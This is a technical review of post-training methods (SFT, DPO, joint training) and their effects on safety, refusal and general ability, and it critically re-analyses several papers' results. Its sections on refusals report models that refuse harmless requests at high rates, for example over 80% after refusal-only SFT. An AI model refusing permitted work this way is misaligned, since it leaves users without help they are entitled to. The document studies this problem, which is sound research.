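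They trained Pythia in both orders. When SFT came last, the models favoured the SFT objective, even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. When DPO came last, training in sequence beat the alternating methods on the DPO loss but did no better, and sometimes much worse, on the SFT loss. MAXRIGHT came closest to optimizing both losses in the runs that compared it with DPO followed by SFT. Mix performed about as well as the alternating methods but took over 50% longer than training in sequence, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little time.

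The Llama experiment used the usual order, SFT and then DPO, as its baseline. Each method trained for four epochs in total. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the preference dataset's test set, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model won. Each cell below gives the win rate, then the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Epochs of SFT, then DPO | λ for the joint methods | In sequence | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
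|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.25 | 57.2%, 73.2% | 81.9%, 73.5% | 88.3%, 74.7% | 86.6%, 72.4% |
| 2, 2 | 0.50 | 65.6%, 72.8% | 84.2%, 73.4% | 85.8%, 72.7% | 86.1%, 73.4% |
| 1, 3 | 0.75 | 59.4%, 72.7% | 88.4%, 72.3% | 87.3%, 75.5% | 83.8%, 74.2% |

Every joint method beat training in sequence by more than 18 points on win rate, but the MMLU scores barely differed. The biggest MMLU gain was 2.8 points, and in two cases an alternating method scored slightly lower than training in sequence. Fernando and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU, but their figures do not support that.

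DPO may have overwritten the style that the model learned in SFT, which would help explain the difference in win rates. The sample answers are consistent with this. Asked what goes in a tackle box, the model trained in sequence replied, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The jointly trained models gave fuller, more orderly answers, much like those in the GPT-4-written SFT data. But the comparison answers were often short and sometimes poor, and a judge that favors long, well-organized answers would score the jointly trained models higher for style alone. The win rate therefore does not show how much of the difference lies in substance.

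The training conditions may also have favoured the joint methods. The joint runs had a stopping rule based on how close they came to a good compromise, while the sequential runs had none. All the Llama runs used the same learning rate, so the experiment does not show how well a shorter or gentler DPO stage would have done. The results are a good reason to try joint training, but they are not evidence that it makes a model safer, because neither the win rate nor MMLU measures how often a model refuses harmful requests or wrongly refuses harmless ones.

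Joint training still requires some staging because DPO needs a reference model. For the Llama experiment, Fernando and colleagues first made one with four epochs of SFT. Joint training also requires both datasets at once. Fernando and colleagues attribute the popularity of sequential training to its simplicity and modularity, which make it easier to manage at scale.

### The non-decoupling theorems

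In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that whichever of SFT and reinforcement learning comes second will always damage the result of the first. Their theorems assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution, so a change of prompts cannot be the cause of the damage.

The first theorem concerns SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It assumes that the SFT model gives every answer exactly the probability it has in the data. Reinforcement learning then reaches the best solution to its own objective. That solution is the exp(r/β) formula behind DPO, so the argument also applies to an idealized version of DPO.

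For example, suppose the SFT data contain two answers to a prompt, equally often, and the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. With β = 1, reinforcement learning changes their probabilities from 0.50 each to 0.73 and 0.27, and the SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 0.81. With β = 0.2, the first answer's probability rises to 0.993 and the SFT loss rises to 2.51.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. A model that matches the data perfectly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so no later change can reduce it. The theorem shows only that the loss will not fall, and the loss stays the same if all the answers the model might give to each prompt earn equal rewards. A rise isn't necessarily harmful. In the example, the model has learned to prefer the better answer, which was the purpose of the second stage. Real SFT stops short of a perfect match, so later training could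 still lower the SFT loss.

For the reverse order, Niu and colleagues first prove that if SFT moves the model only a short distance from the reinforcement-learning solution, it can raise the average reward by only a limited amount. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an average KL divergence of 0.02, the limit is 0.2, so some improvement is still possible.

The stronger theorem rules out improvement, but only by assuming that any move away from the reinforcement-learning solution reduces the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, and that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. These two assumptions directly imply a lower reward. The first can easily fail, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not maximize the reward alone. In the example above, it leaves the better answer with a probability of 0.73. Further SFT on that answer alone would raise its probability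 towards one and increase the average reward.

Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a dataset of 10,657 English sentences that linguists labelled as grammatical or not. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, not DPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss on test examples jumped at once and eventually exceeded that of the original model. This loss depends on the exact wording of the target answer, so it can rise even if the model still labels sentences correctly.

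When SFT followed GRPO, the reward dropped sharply. The final model labelled about 67.2% of sentences correctly, compared with 69.5% for the model before any training. Conflicting objectives don't easily explain this result, because both stages trained the model towards the same correct labels. A problem with the SFT run could explain it just as well. The experiment also had no jointly trained model for comparison, so it doesn't directly support the paper's advice to treat the two stages as a single optimization problem.

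*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (NeurIPS 2025) treats SFT as a special case of learning an implicit reward, which places SFT and DPO within the same mathematical framework. If that is right, the two objectives are not inherently opposed, though they can still conflict when their data favour different behaviour, as in the example behind the lower bound.

### Other single-stage methods

Fernando and colleagues mention other methods that combine the stages by adding a regularization term to SFT in place of a separate preference stage, rewriting the SFT objective, or training on demonstrations and preferences together. They argue that these methods limit a developer's freedom to use different datasets for SFT and preference training. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT don't have this restriction.

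*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage to train models for reasoning. The model learns from example solutions and its own attempts at the same time. The method balances the two according to entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's output probabilities are. Fu and colleagues report gains of 9.0% on five mathematics benchmarks and 10.9% on three benchmarks outside the training domain, compared with models trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT stage. Because of that baseline, the gains do not show an advantage over training in sequence.

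Niu and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from related settings is mixed. They cite *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, in which Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined SFT and reinforcement learning in vision-language models in two stages, by interleaving them, and with a gradual transition, and found that none of these methods produced the hoped-for synergy. They also cite *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, in which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a stronger SFT model consistently led to better results after large-scale reinforcement learning. A good first stage can still be worth having even if the second stage erases part of it.

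## SFT, DPO and SFT followed by DPO compared on the same safety data

Unlike Fernando and colleagues, Sun and colleagues measured safety. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 10,000 safety prompts in three ways: SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO.

The prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts with pairs of answers labelled for safety. GPT-4o-mini wrote a refusal to each prompt, and these refusals were the targets in SFT and the chosen answers in DPO. The rejected answers in DPO were the most unsafe ones in the original dataset. When DPO follows SFT, only the loss and the rejected answers are new, so a change of prompts cannot explain any damage DPO does.

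Four of the ten tests concern safety, and a higher score is better on all ten. XSTest, WildChat and Stereotype measure how often the model refuses unsafe prompts, toxic messages from real users, and questions built on stereotypes. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request. Among the others, SimpleQA contains short factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions such as a word limit. HHH tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on text altered to mislead the model.

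| Test | Qwen: start | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Llama: start | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.5 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 41.4 | 65.8 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 59.4 |
| Stereotype | 96.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 63.6 | 95.5 | 56.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
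| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 51.9 | 67.3 | 57.1 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
| HHH | 88.8 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 66.9 | 46.3 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 34.5 |

Adding DPO after SFT makes both models more resistant to jailbreaks and worse at following instructions. On Qwen, StrongReject rises from 90.5 to 95.5 and IFEval falls from 57.3 to 51.9. On Llama, StrongReject has little room to rise, and IFEval falls from 57.1 to 43.3. One of Llama's safety scores, Stereotype, also falls from 89.1 to 72.6, which is odd after more training in refusal. The Stereotype test counts refusals, so a model that disputed the stereotype instead of refusing would also lose points.

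On Llama, DPO alone does about as much damage as SFT followed by DPO, which suggests that the losses don't come from DPO overwriting what SFT taught. DPO alone lowers IFEval to 41.2 and Stereotype to 70.3, both slightly below the scores after both stages. On Qwen, IFEval falls by 7.0 points after SFT alone, 1.1 after DPO alone and 12.4 after the sequence, which is more than the two separate drops combined. The squeezing effect could explain the extra loss, since SFT on refusals should make the unsafe answers unlikely before DPO begins. But the same reasoning would predict extra damage on Llama, where there was none.

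SFT ran for three epochs and DPO for one, so the models that went through both stages also trained for longest. A run with a fourth epoch of SFT would have shown how much of the change came from more training. SFT alone can do this kind of damage. In *HARC* (2026), safety SFT on Llama and Qwen models lowered IFEval from 0.69 to between 0.46 and 0.58.

Sun and colleagues report no error bars, and they give two different GPQA scores for the Qwen SFT model, 34.2 in one table and 33.0 in another. A difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence, but Llama's 14-point fall on IFEval is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

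### The average gain

Sun and colleagues also condense each row of ten scores into one number, the average gain. Their figures match the mean of the ten relative changes from the starting model:

Average gain = (1/10) Σ (after − before) / before

For SFT followed by DPO on Qwen, the relative change in score is +311% on WildChat, +113% on StrongReject, +41% on XSTest and +3% on Stereotype. Scores fall on all six general tests, by between 0.5% (HHH) and 84% (SimpleQA). The average of the ten changes is 33.98%, which matches the published figure.

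About 31 of those 34 points come from WildChat alone. The refusal rate on that test started at 16%, so a rise to 65.8% counts as more than a tripling of the original score. A model that had started at 60% could not have gained more than 67%. Taking WildChat out gives a different picture:

| Model and training | Average gain on ten tests | Points from WildChat | Average on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
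| Qwen, SFT | 33.9% | 30.1 | 4.2% |
| Qwen, DPO | 16.7% | 15.9 | 0.9% |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 34.0% | 31.1 | 3.2% |
| Llama, SFT | 20.2% | 21.6 | −1.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 4.5% | 17.1 | −13.9% |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 19.7% | 27.6 | −8.7% |

Adding DPO after SFT barely changes the published average gain, which goes from 33.91% to 33.98% on Qwen and from 20.19% to 19.74% on Llama. The small rise on Qwen depends on WildChat, where the score rose by 1.6 points between the stages. Without that increase, Qwen's average gain would have fallen to about 33.0%. WildChat has only 219 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about three points. On the other nine tests, adding DPO makes both models worse on average, and clearly so for Llama.

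SimpleQA distorts the average in the opposite direction. Its fall of 2.8 percentage points on Qwen affects the average more than four times as much as IFEval's fall of 12.4 points, because its starting score was so low. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores. The individual scores deserve most of the weight, including in comparisons that use the average gain to show the benefit of projecting the safety gradient.

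### Refusals of harmless requests

XSTest was designed to detect over-refusal. It contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 100. *SafeEvo* (2026), which also trains models with SFT and DPO, uses the safe prompts to measure over-refusal.

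Two models that comply with harmful requests equally often can differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested released models on requests translated into dozens of languages. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each complied with 0.4% of the harmful requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless ones and Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5%. The true refusal rates for harmless requests may be lower, because expert raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

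Over-refusal is a particular danger when every training answer is a refusal. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models with SFT on refusals alone. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. The models that Sun and colleagues trained cannot have over-refused this much, since they still followed more than half of IFEval's instructions after SFT, but milder over-refusal could account for some of their IFEval losses.

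Zbib and colleagues then mixed helpful answers into the SFT data and ran DPO on the resulting model. Half of the preference pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, and the other half ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The test set had 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones, all written in Arabic by people. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

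| Model | Start | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3, 69.9 | 18.6, 92.4 | 13.7, 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5, 71.1 | 22.6, 92.8 | 17.9, 86.1 |
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4, 86.2 | 16.5, 92.3 | 16.3, 88.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6, 79.6 | 22.0, 92.8 | 31.3, 96.2 |

DPO made the two Qwen models refuse fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, and made Llama refuse more of both. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, refused fewer harmful prompts and about as many harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates roughly measures how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it narrowed for every model except Qwen2.5-7B. In most cases, then, DPO changed how readily the model refused prompts in general without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. The SFT results are slightly inflated because Zbib and colleagues chose the SFT settings partly by their scores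 on these same prompts.

DPO runs can also differ widely for reasons unrelated to safety data. Two Llama runs trained with another kind of harmless pair refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. The only recorded difference between them was the order of the examples in the training file. Zbib and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the order, because the training software reshuffled the examples anyway, and they describe the result as a sign of fragility. The gap is larger than the effect of any stage in the table, and most comparisons of SFT and DPO rely on a single run of each.

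Refusals could also explain the fall on SimpleQA. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B released after its SFT and DPO stages. The DPO checkpoint refused more factual prompts but also made more claims that the evidence supported, so a model can refuse more often without having lost knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score barely changed between the stages, which also suggests that its knowledge was largely intact, though other kinds of test are needed to tell whether knowledge was lost or became inaccessible.

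### Fluent refusals gained and lost in Hausa

Refusal rates do not show whether a refusal makes sense. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, examined whether refusals make sense in Hausa, a major West African language that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes badly. They machine-translated the prompts and answers in 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples and had people correct 3,000 of the examples. They ran SFT and then DPO on either the corrected examples or all 10,000, using the same set for both stages. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. The quality score below is the share of answers to harmful prompts rated high quality, plus half the share rated medium.

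| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT on 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. The claim about SFT is well supported, but the claim about DPO is doubtful. The simpler reading is that DPO undid SFT, because after DPO every score in the table is close to where it was before any training. DPO reduced false refusals, but it also removed nearly all the fluency that SFT had added.

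The sample answers support this reading. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model and both DPO models rambled about the shop instead of refusing. SFT on the corrected examples had produced a fluent refusal. On a harmless question about a Hausa food, the untrained model and both DPO models switched to Chinese, while both SFT models answered in Hausa but got the answer wrong. All five models nonetheless have a refusal rate of 100%, because the judge counted any harmless reply as safe, including gibberish.

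The 7,000 uncorrected examples were poor preference data because their pairs often consisted of two safe answers, much like the pairs of refusals that undid safety training in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. But DPO on the 3,000 corrected examples did just as much damage, so the poor pairs cannot be the whole explanation. Displacement should also push a model toward new behavior, not back to its original behavior. A technical fault could also produce this pattern, for example if DPO had started from the original weights without the LoRA matrices from SFT. The published scores cannot rule out such a fault, so the apparent forgetting is striking but not firmly established.

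### When DPO repeats the work of SFT

A second stage can also change the first stage's results very little. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. This is not a safety task, but the study includes a control that the safety experiments lack, an SFT-only run that continued for ten epochs. Its accuracy peaked at 89.87% in the ninth epoch. DPO from that checkpoint reached 90.05%, while DPO alone reached 89.46%. DPO therefore added 0.18 points after more SFT had stopped helping, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. Feng and Yang ran each version once and do not treat the differences as statistically significant.

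The small effect is unsurprising given how they built the preference pairs. The chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one. With only two possible labels, if the model gives the correct one probability p, the loss as Feng and Yang write it (without a reference model) is

L = −log σ(β · log(p / (1 − p)))

When β is 1, σ(log(p / (1 − p))) equals p, so the loss is −log p, the SFT loss. The experiments used β = 0.2, which changes the size of the updates but not which answer they make more likely. DPO was therefore close to another round of SFT, so there was little conflict between the two stages and little to gain from combining them.

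Feng and Yang's second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, did involve two different answers, the real continuation and one from the model. The best gains from DPO were 0.19 and 0.28 points on a measure of textual overlap. The SFT model's scores varied by about as much when they changed only the random seed for generating text.

In a setting closer to real development, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) also found that preference data added little (*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*). Three teams of scholars spent about a year writing answers grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. They produced 2,782 SFT examples and 5,386 preference pairs, which the researchers mixed into the much larger datasets of an existing pipeline for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The team leaders then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They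 preferred the model with the new SFT data in 51.3% of judgments and the ordinary model in 14.4%. They preferred the model that also had the new preference pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the one without them in 20.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166).

Both versions, including the one the paper calls "SFT-Only", went through the pipeline's usual DPO stage. The experiment therefore compares the value of two sets of data and does not show the effect of adding or removing DPO. The new SFT data also more than doubled the average answer length, and longer answers tended to win.

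General test scores hardly changed. MMLU was 56.3% for the ordinary model, 56.0% with the new SFT data, and 56.1% with the new preference pairs added as well. But the new examples made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data, and the new pairs about 3% of the preference data, so these scores don't show what a stage made up entirely of refusals would do.

### Why DPO helps after SFT in some experiments

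In two other experiments on safety data, DPO after SFT made models more useful. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M, a small base model from Meta, on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, on preference pairs in six languages. About 15% of the pairs concerned safety and the rest were general requests. The harm rates and win rates for Aya are based on GPT-4's judgments.

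| Model and measure | Start | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, harmless answers | 42% | 48% | 36% | 44% |
| OPT-350M, helpful answers | 22% | 56% | 46% | 66% |
| Aya 23, harmful answers (lower is better) | 30.8% | 11.2% | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| Aya 23, win rate against the starting model | n/a | 67.4% | 48% | 71% |

The OPT-350M harmlessness and helpfulness scores each come from 50 prompts, so one answer is worth two percentage points. From SFT alone to SFT followed by DPO, harmlessness fell from 48% to 44%, a difference of two answers, and helpfulness rose from 56% to 66%, a difference of five. Neither change is reliable, but the earlier rise in helpfulness from 22% to 56% after SFT is much more so. SFT alone has a higher harmlessness score than the combined model, although Pant's abstract says the combined model beats the others on every measure.

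The harmlessness measure is also crude. Pant selected prompts containing the words "kill", "murder" or "rape", limited the answers to 50 tokens, and counted an answer as harmful if a reward model scored it below −3. The reward model was trained on human preferences about answers in general, so it can give a low score to an answer that is poor but harmless.

The Aya results have a firmer basis because people also rated a sample of the answers. They judged more answers harmful than GPT-4 did, but ranked the four models in the same order. The increase in harm after DPO is less certain. On the full set of prompts written by native speakers, SFT and SFT followed by DPO produced nearly equal shares of harmful answers, 10.5% and 10.6% on culturally specific prompts and 12.6% and 12.9% on the others. Training did not improve every general ability. All the trained models translated worse than the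 starting model, which Aakanksha and colleagues attribute to the lack of translation examples in the training data.

When researchers trained the same model on safety data with SFT alone and with DPO alone, SFT generally improved safety more. This was true of OPT-350M, Aya 23 and Qwen, and of Llama on every safety test except StrongReject, where the two methods were level. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model before its safety SFT, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. It notes that DPO training metrics compare two fixed answers, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates. However, the training setup favoured SFT in some of these comparisons. Sun and colleagues ran SFT for three epochs and DPO for one. Pant ran SFT for two epochs and DPO for one, and also restricted DPO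 to LoRA.

The results vary more on how DPO after SFT affects usefulness, probably partly because of the training data. Both Pant and Aakanksha et al. included many ordinary requests in their preference data, and their models became more helpful. Sun et al. used only refusals as chosen answers, and their models became worse at following instructions. When they mixed general examples into the training, Llama recovered much of its IFEval score but lost some resistance to jailbreaks.

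The results also depend on the starting model. OPT-350M had never been trained as an assistant, so it had a lot of room to improve. Qwen and Llama had already been fine-tuned by their developers, so further training could damage more of their existing abilities. Even fine-tuned models can respond differently to the same data. DPO after SFT lowered Llama's IFEval score far more than Qwen's, and in the Arabic experiment it made Llama refuse more harmless requests while the Qwen models refused fewer.

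It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from the tests. GPT-4's preferences and a reward model's scores measure how good an answer seems overall, whereas IFEval checks whether it follows specific instructions. A model could therefore improve on the first two and get worse on IFEval. Neither Pant nor Aakanksha and colleagues ran IFEval, so their models may have had losses like Llama's that their tests could not detect.

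## What changes with the order of stages and the relation between objectives

Experiments on safety data disagree about what DPO does after SFT, and the reason is hard to find because their data, starting models and tests all differ. Bhandari and colleagues held most of this constant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages of DPO, so the loss function stayed the same, and varied only the two objectives and their order. The later stage damaged or improved the results of the earlier one, depending on the pair of objectives.

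### Sequential DPO on four pairs of objectives

Bhandari and colleagues took each pair of objectives from one public dataset. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, and PKU-SafeRLHF each supplied harmlessness and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback contain separate ratings for several qualities of an answer. The researchers used verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback. Each stage made one pass over up to 9,000 preference pairs (about 2,000 for HelpSteer2) and trained only LoRA matrices, which amount to about 1% of the model's parameters.

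They scored both objectives after every stage against the original model. The reward margin is h from the DPO loss, which is the growth in the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers, multiplied by β = 0.3. A margin of 0.925 means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have typically risen about 22-fold. The accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the gap has grown. By definition, the original model has a margin of zero and an accuracy of 50%. Neither score requires the model to write anything, so a high harmlessness score doesn't show that the model refuses harmful requests.

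The table gives the scores of the first objective just after its own stage and again after the second stage.

| Data | First objective | Second objective | Margin of the first | Accuracy of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
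| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

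On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%, while harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. Bhandari and colleagues found no pair of answers that the helpfulness and harmlessness sets ranked in opposite ways, so directly contradictory labels cannot be the cause. The two sets also share fewer than 1% of their prompts.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 during helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the harmlessness signal, since many of the pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. The helpfulness data may also have contributed, because their chosen answers were mostly benign and so taught harmlessness as well. When training began with these data, harmlessness accuracy rose to 73.5%, while helpfulness accuracy reached 67.3%.

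The results of the reverse order on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to interpret, because the helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. This can happen because the margin is an average. If nine pairs lose 0.1 each and a tenth gains 5, the average rises even though nine pairs got worse. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence, which seems right, since a large gain on a few pairs doesn't help with the others.

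The model improved on both UltraFeedback objectives, instruction following and honesty, in both orders, but the two are nearly the same objective. Training on instruction following alone gave 84.3% honesty accuracy, higher than the 82.4% from training on honesty alone. The second stage was therefore more like a second pass over similar data than a test of whether the model retains a different objective learned earlier.

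### The same objective trained first or second

The HH-RLHF percentages overstate the effect of training order. The 23.6% and 68.8% figures are for different objectives, so the gap between them reflects the difference between harmlessness and helpfulness as much as the difference in order. A fairer test would compare the same objective's final accuracy when it was trained first and when it was trained second.

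| Objective | Final accuracy, trained first | Final accuracy, trained second |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | 87.8% | 87.9% |
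| UltraFeedback honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% |

The largest difference between the two orders is 3.8 points. Most objectives did slightly better when trained second, but harmlessness did slightly better when trained first on both datasets. Training on harmlessness first therefore gave a model that did better on both objectives. This lead is at most 2.4 points and could easily be luck, because there was only one run per order and an accuracy near 60% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

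The damage to an objective also depended surprisingly little on whether the model had just been trained on it. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 after a helpfulness stage and by 0.508 when it came first, with no helpfulness training to forget. In all eight runs, the second stage moved the first stage's objective in the same direction as the same training did when applied to the original model, though not always by the same amount. Verbosity training hardly changed coherence in the original model, but lowered it by 0.205 after a coherence stage.

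"Forgetting" may thus be a slightly misleading word for what happened on HH-RLHF, because harmlessness training interferes with helpfulness whether or not the model has recently learned it. Developers could test for this with little compute by training the original model on the new objective alone and measuring the effect on the old one. They can't reliably predict the result from the names of the objectives, since helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin with one dataset and raised it with the other.

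### Changes in individual preference pairs

An average can hide many changes in both directions. Bhandari and colleagues tracked the gap in average log-probability per token between the two answers in each pair. Averaging per token keeps long answers from dominating the result. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the average helpfulness gap shrank, but the gap grew in 39.3% of pairs. On UltraFeedback, the average gap grew strongly, but the gap shrank in about a fifth of pairs.

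A per-token measure can reverse the result. After coherence training, both the reward margin and the accuracy for verbosity fell, but the per-token gap improved in 60.9% of the verbosity pairs. Answer length could explain this difference, because the preferred answer in a verbosity pair is usually the longer one. If a chosen answer of 200 tokens loses 0.01 per token and a rejected answer of 50 tokens loses 0.03 per token, the chosen answer loses 2 in total and the rejected one loses 1.5. The gap between the totals then narrows by 0.5, while the per-token gap widens by 0.02. DPO trains on the totals, and by that measure the model got worse at preferring verbose answers.

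Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the pairs by their per-token gap after the first stage and split them into quarters. The top quarter holds the pairs the model ranked correctly with the most confidence. During harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, this quarter of the helpfulness pairs lost the most, 0.093 on average, while the bottom quarter did not change. On UltraFeedback, the top quarter gained the most, 0.805 in one order and 1.027 in the other, compared with 0.106 and 0.019 for the bottom quarter. The harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF showed a milder version of the same pattern.

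The sorting itself could explain part of the HH-RLHF result. Some pairs are in the top quarter because the first stage happened to raise them unusually far, and those would tend to fall back under almost any further training. On the other two datasets, the top quarter gained despite this tendency, so those gains are harder to dismiss as an effect of sorting.

### Gradients at right angles

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether interference arises because two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions, as Sun and colleagues suppose. At intervals during each second stage, they computed the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch of pairs and measured the cosine between it and the current training gradient. The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions, +1 when they point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles.

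The averages for the eight runs lay between −0.007 and +0.028. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the changes. They think gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the old data fit the results better, and describe the evidence as suggestive.

The UltraFeedback runs cast doubt on the gradient cosine measurement. Training on either objective greatly improved the other, so their gradients should point in similar directions, but the average cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. If the measurement doesn't detect agreement between two nearly identical objectives, it would probably also fail to detect opposition between conflicting ones.

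Noise could produce this result. The gradient from a small batch has a component shared across the dataset and a large component specific to those few examples. For two unrelated batches, the specific components are usually nearly orthogonal, which pulls the cosine toward zero. If the shared component were a tenth of the length of each gradient, a true cosine of −0.7 would be measured as about 0.1 × 0.1 × (−0.7) = −0.007. Bhandari and colleagues chose the size of the fixed batch to fit the available memory, and logged only five to eight measurements per run. Averaging each gradient over many more examples before taking the cosine would reduce the noise.

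A cosine of −0.007 may also differ from chance. The LoRA matrices contain 83,886,080 trainable parameters. For independent random directions in a space of that size, the typical cosine has a magnitude of 1/√83,886,080, or about 0.0001, and −0.007 is about 64 times larger in magnitude. But real gradients tend to concentrate in far fewer directions. If they behaved as though there were only 10,000, the typical chance magnitude would be 0.01. Determining whether the small cosines contain a signal would require a baseline from unrelated batches of real data.

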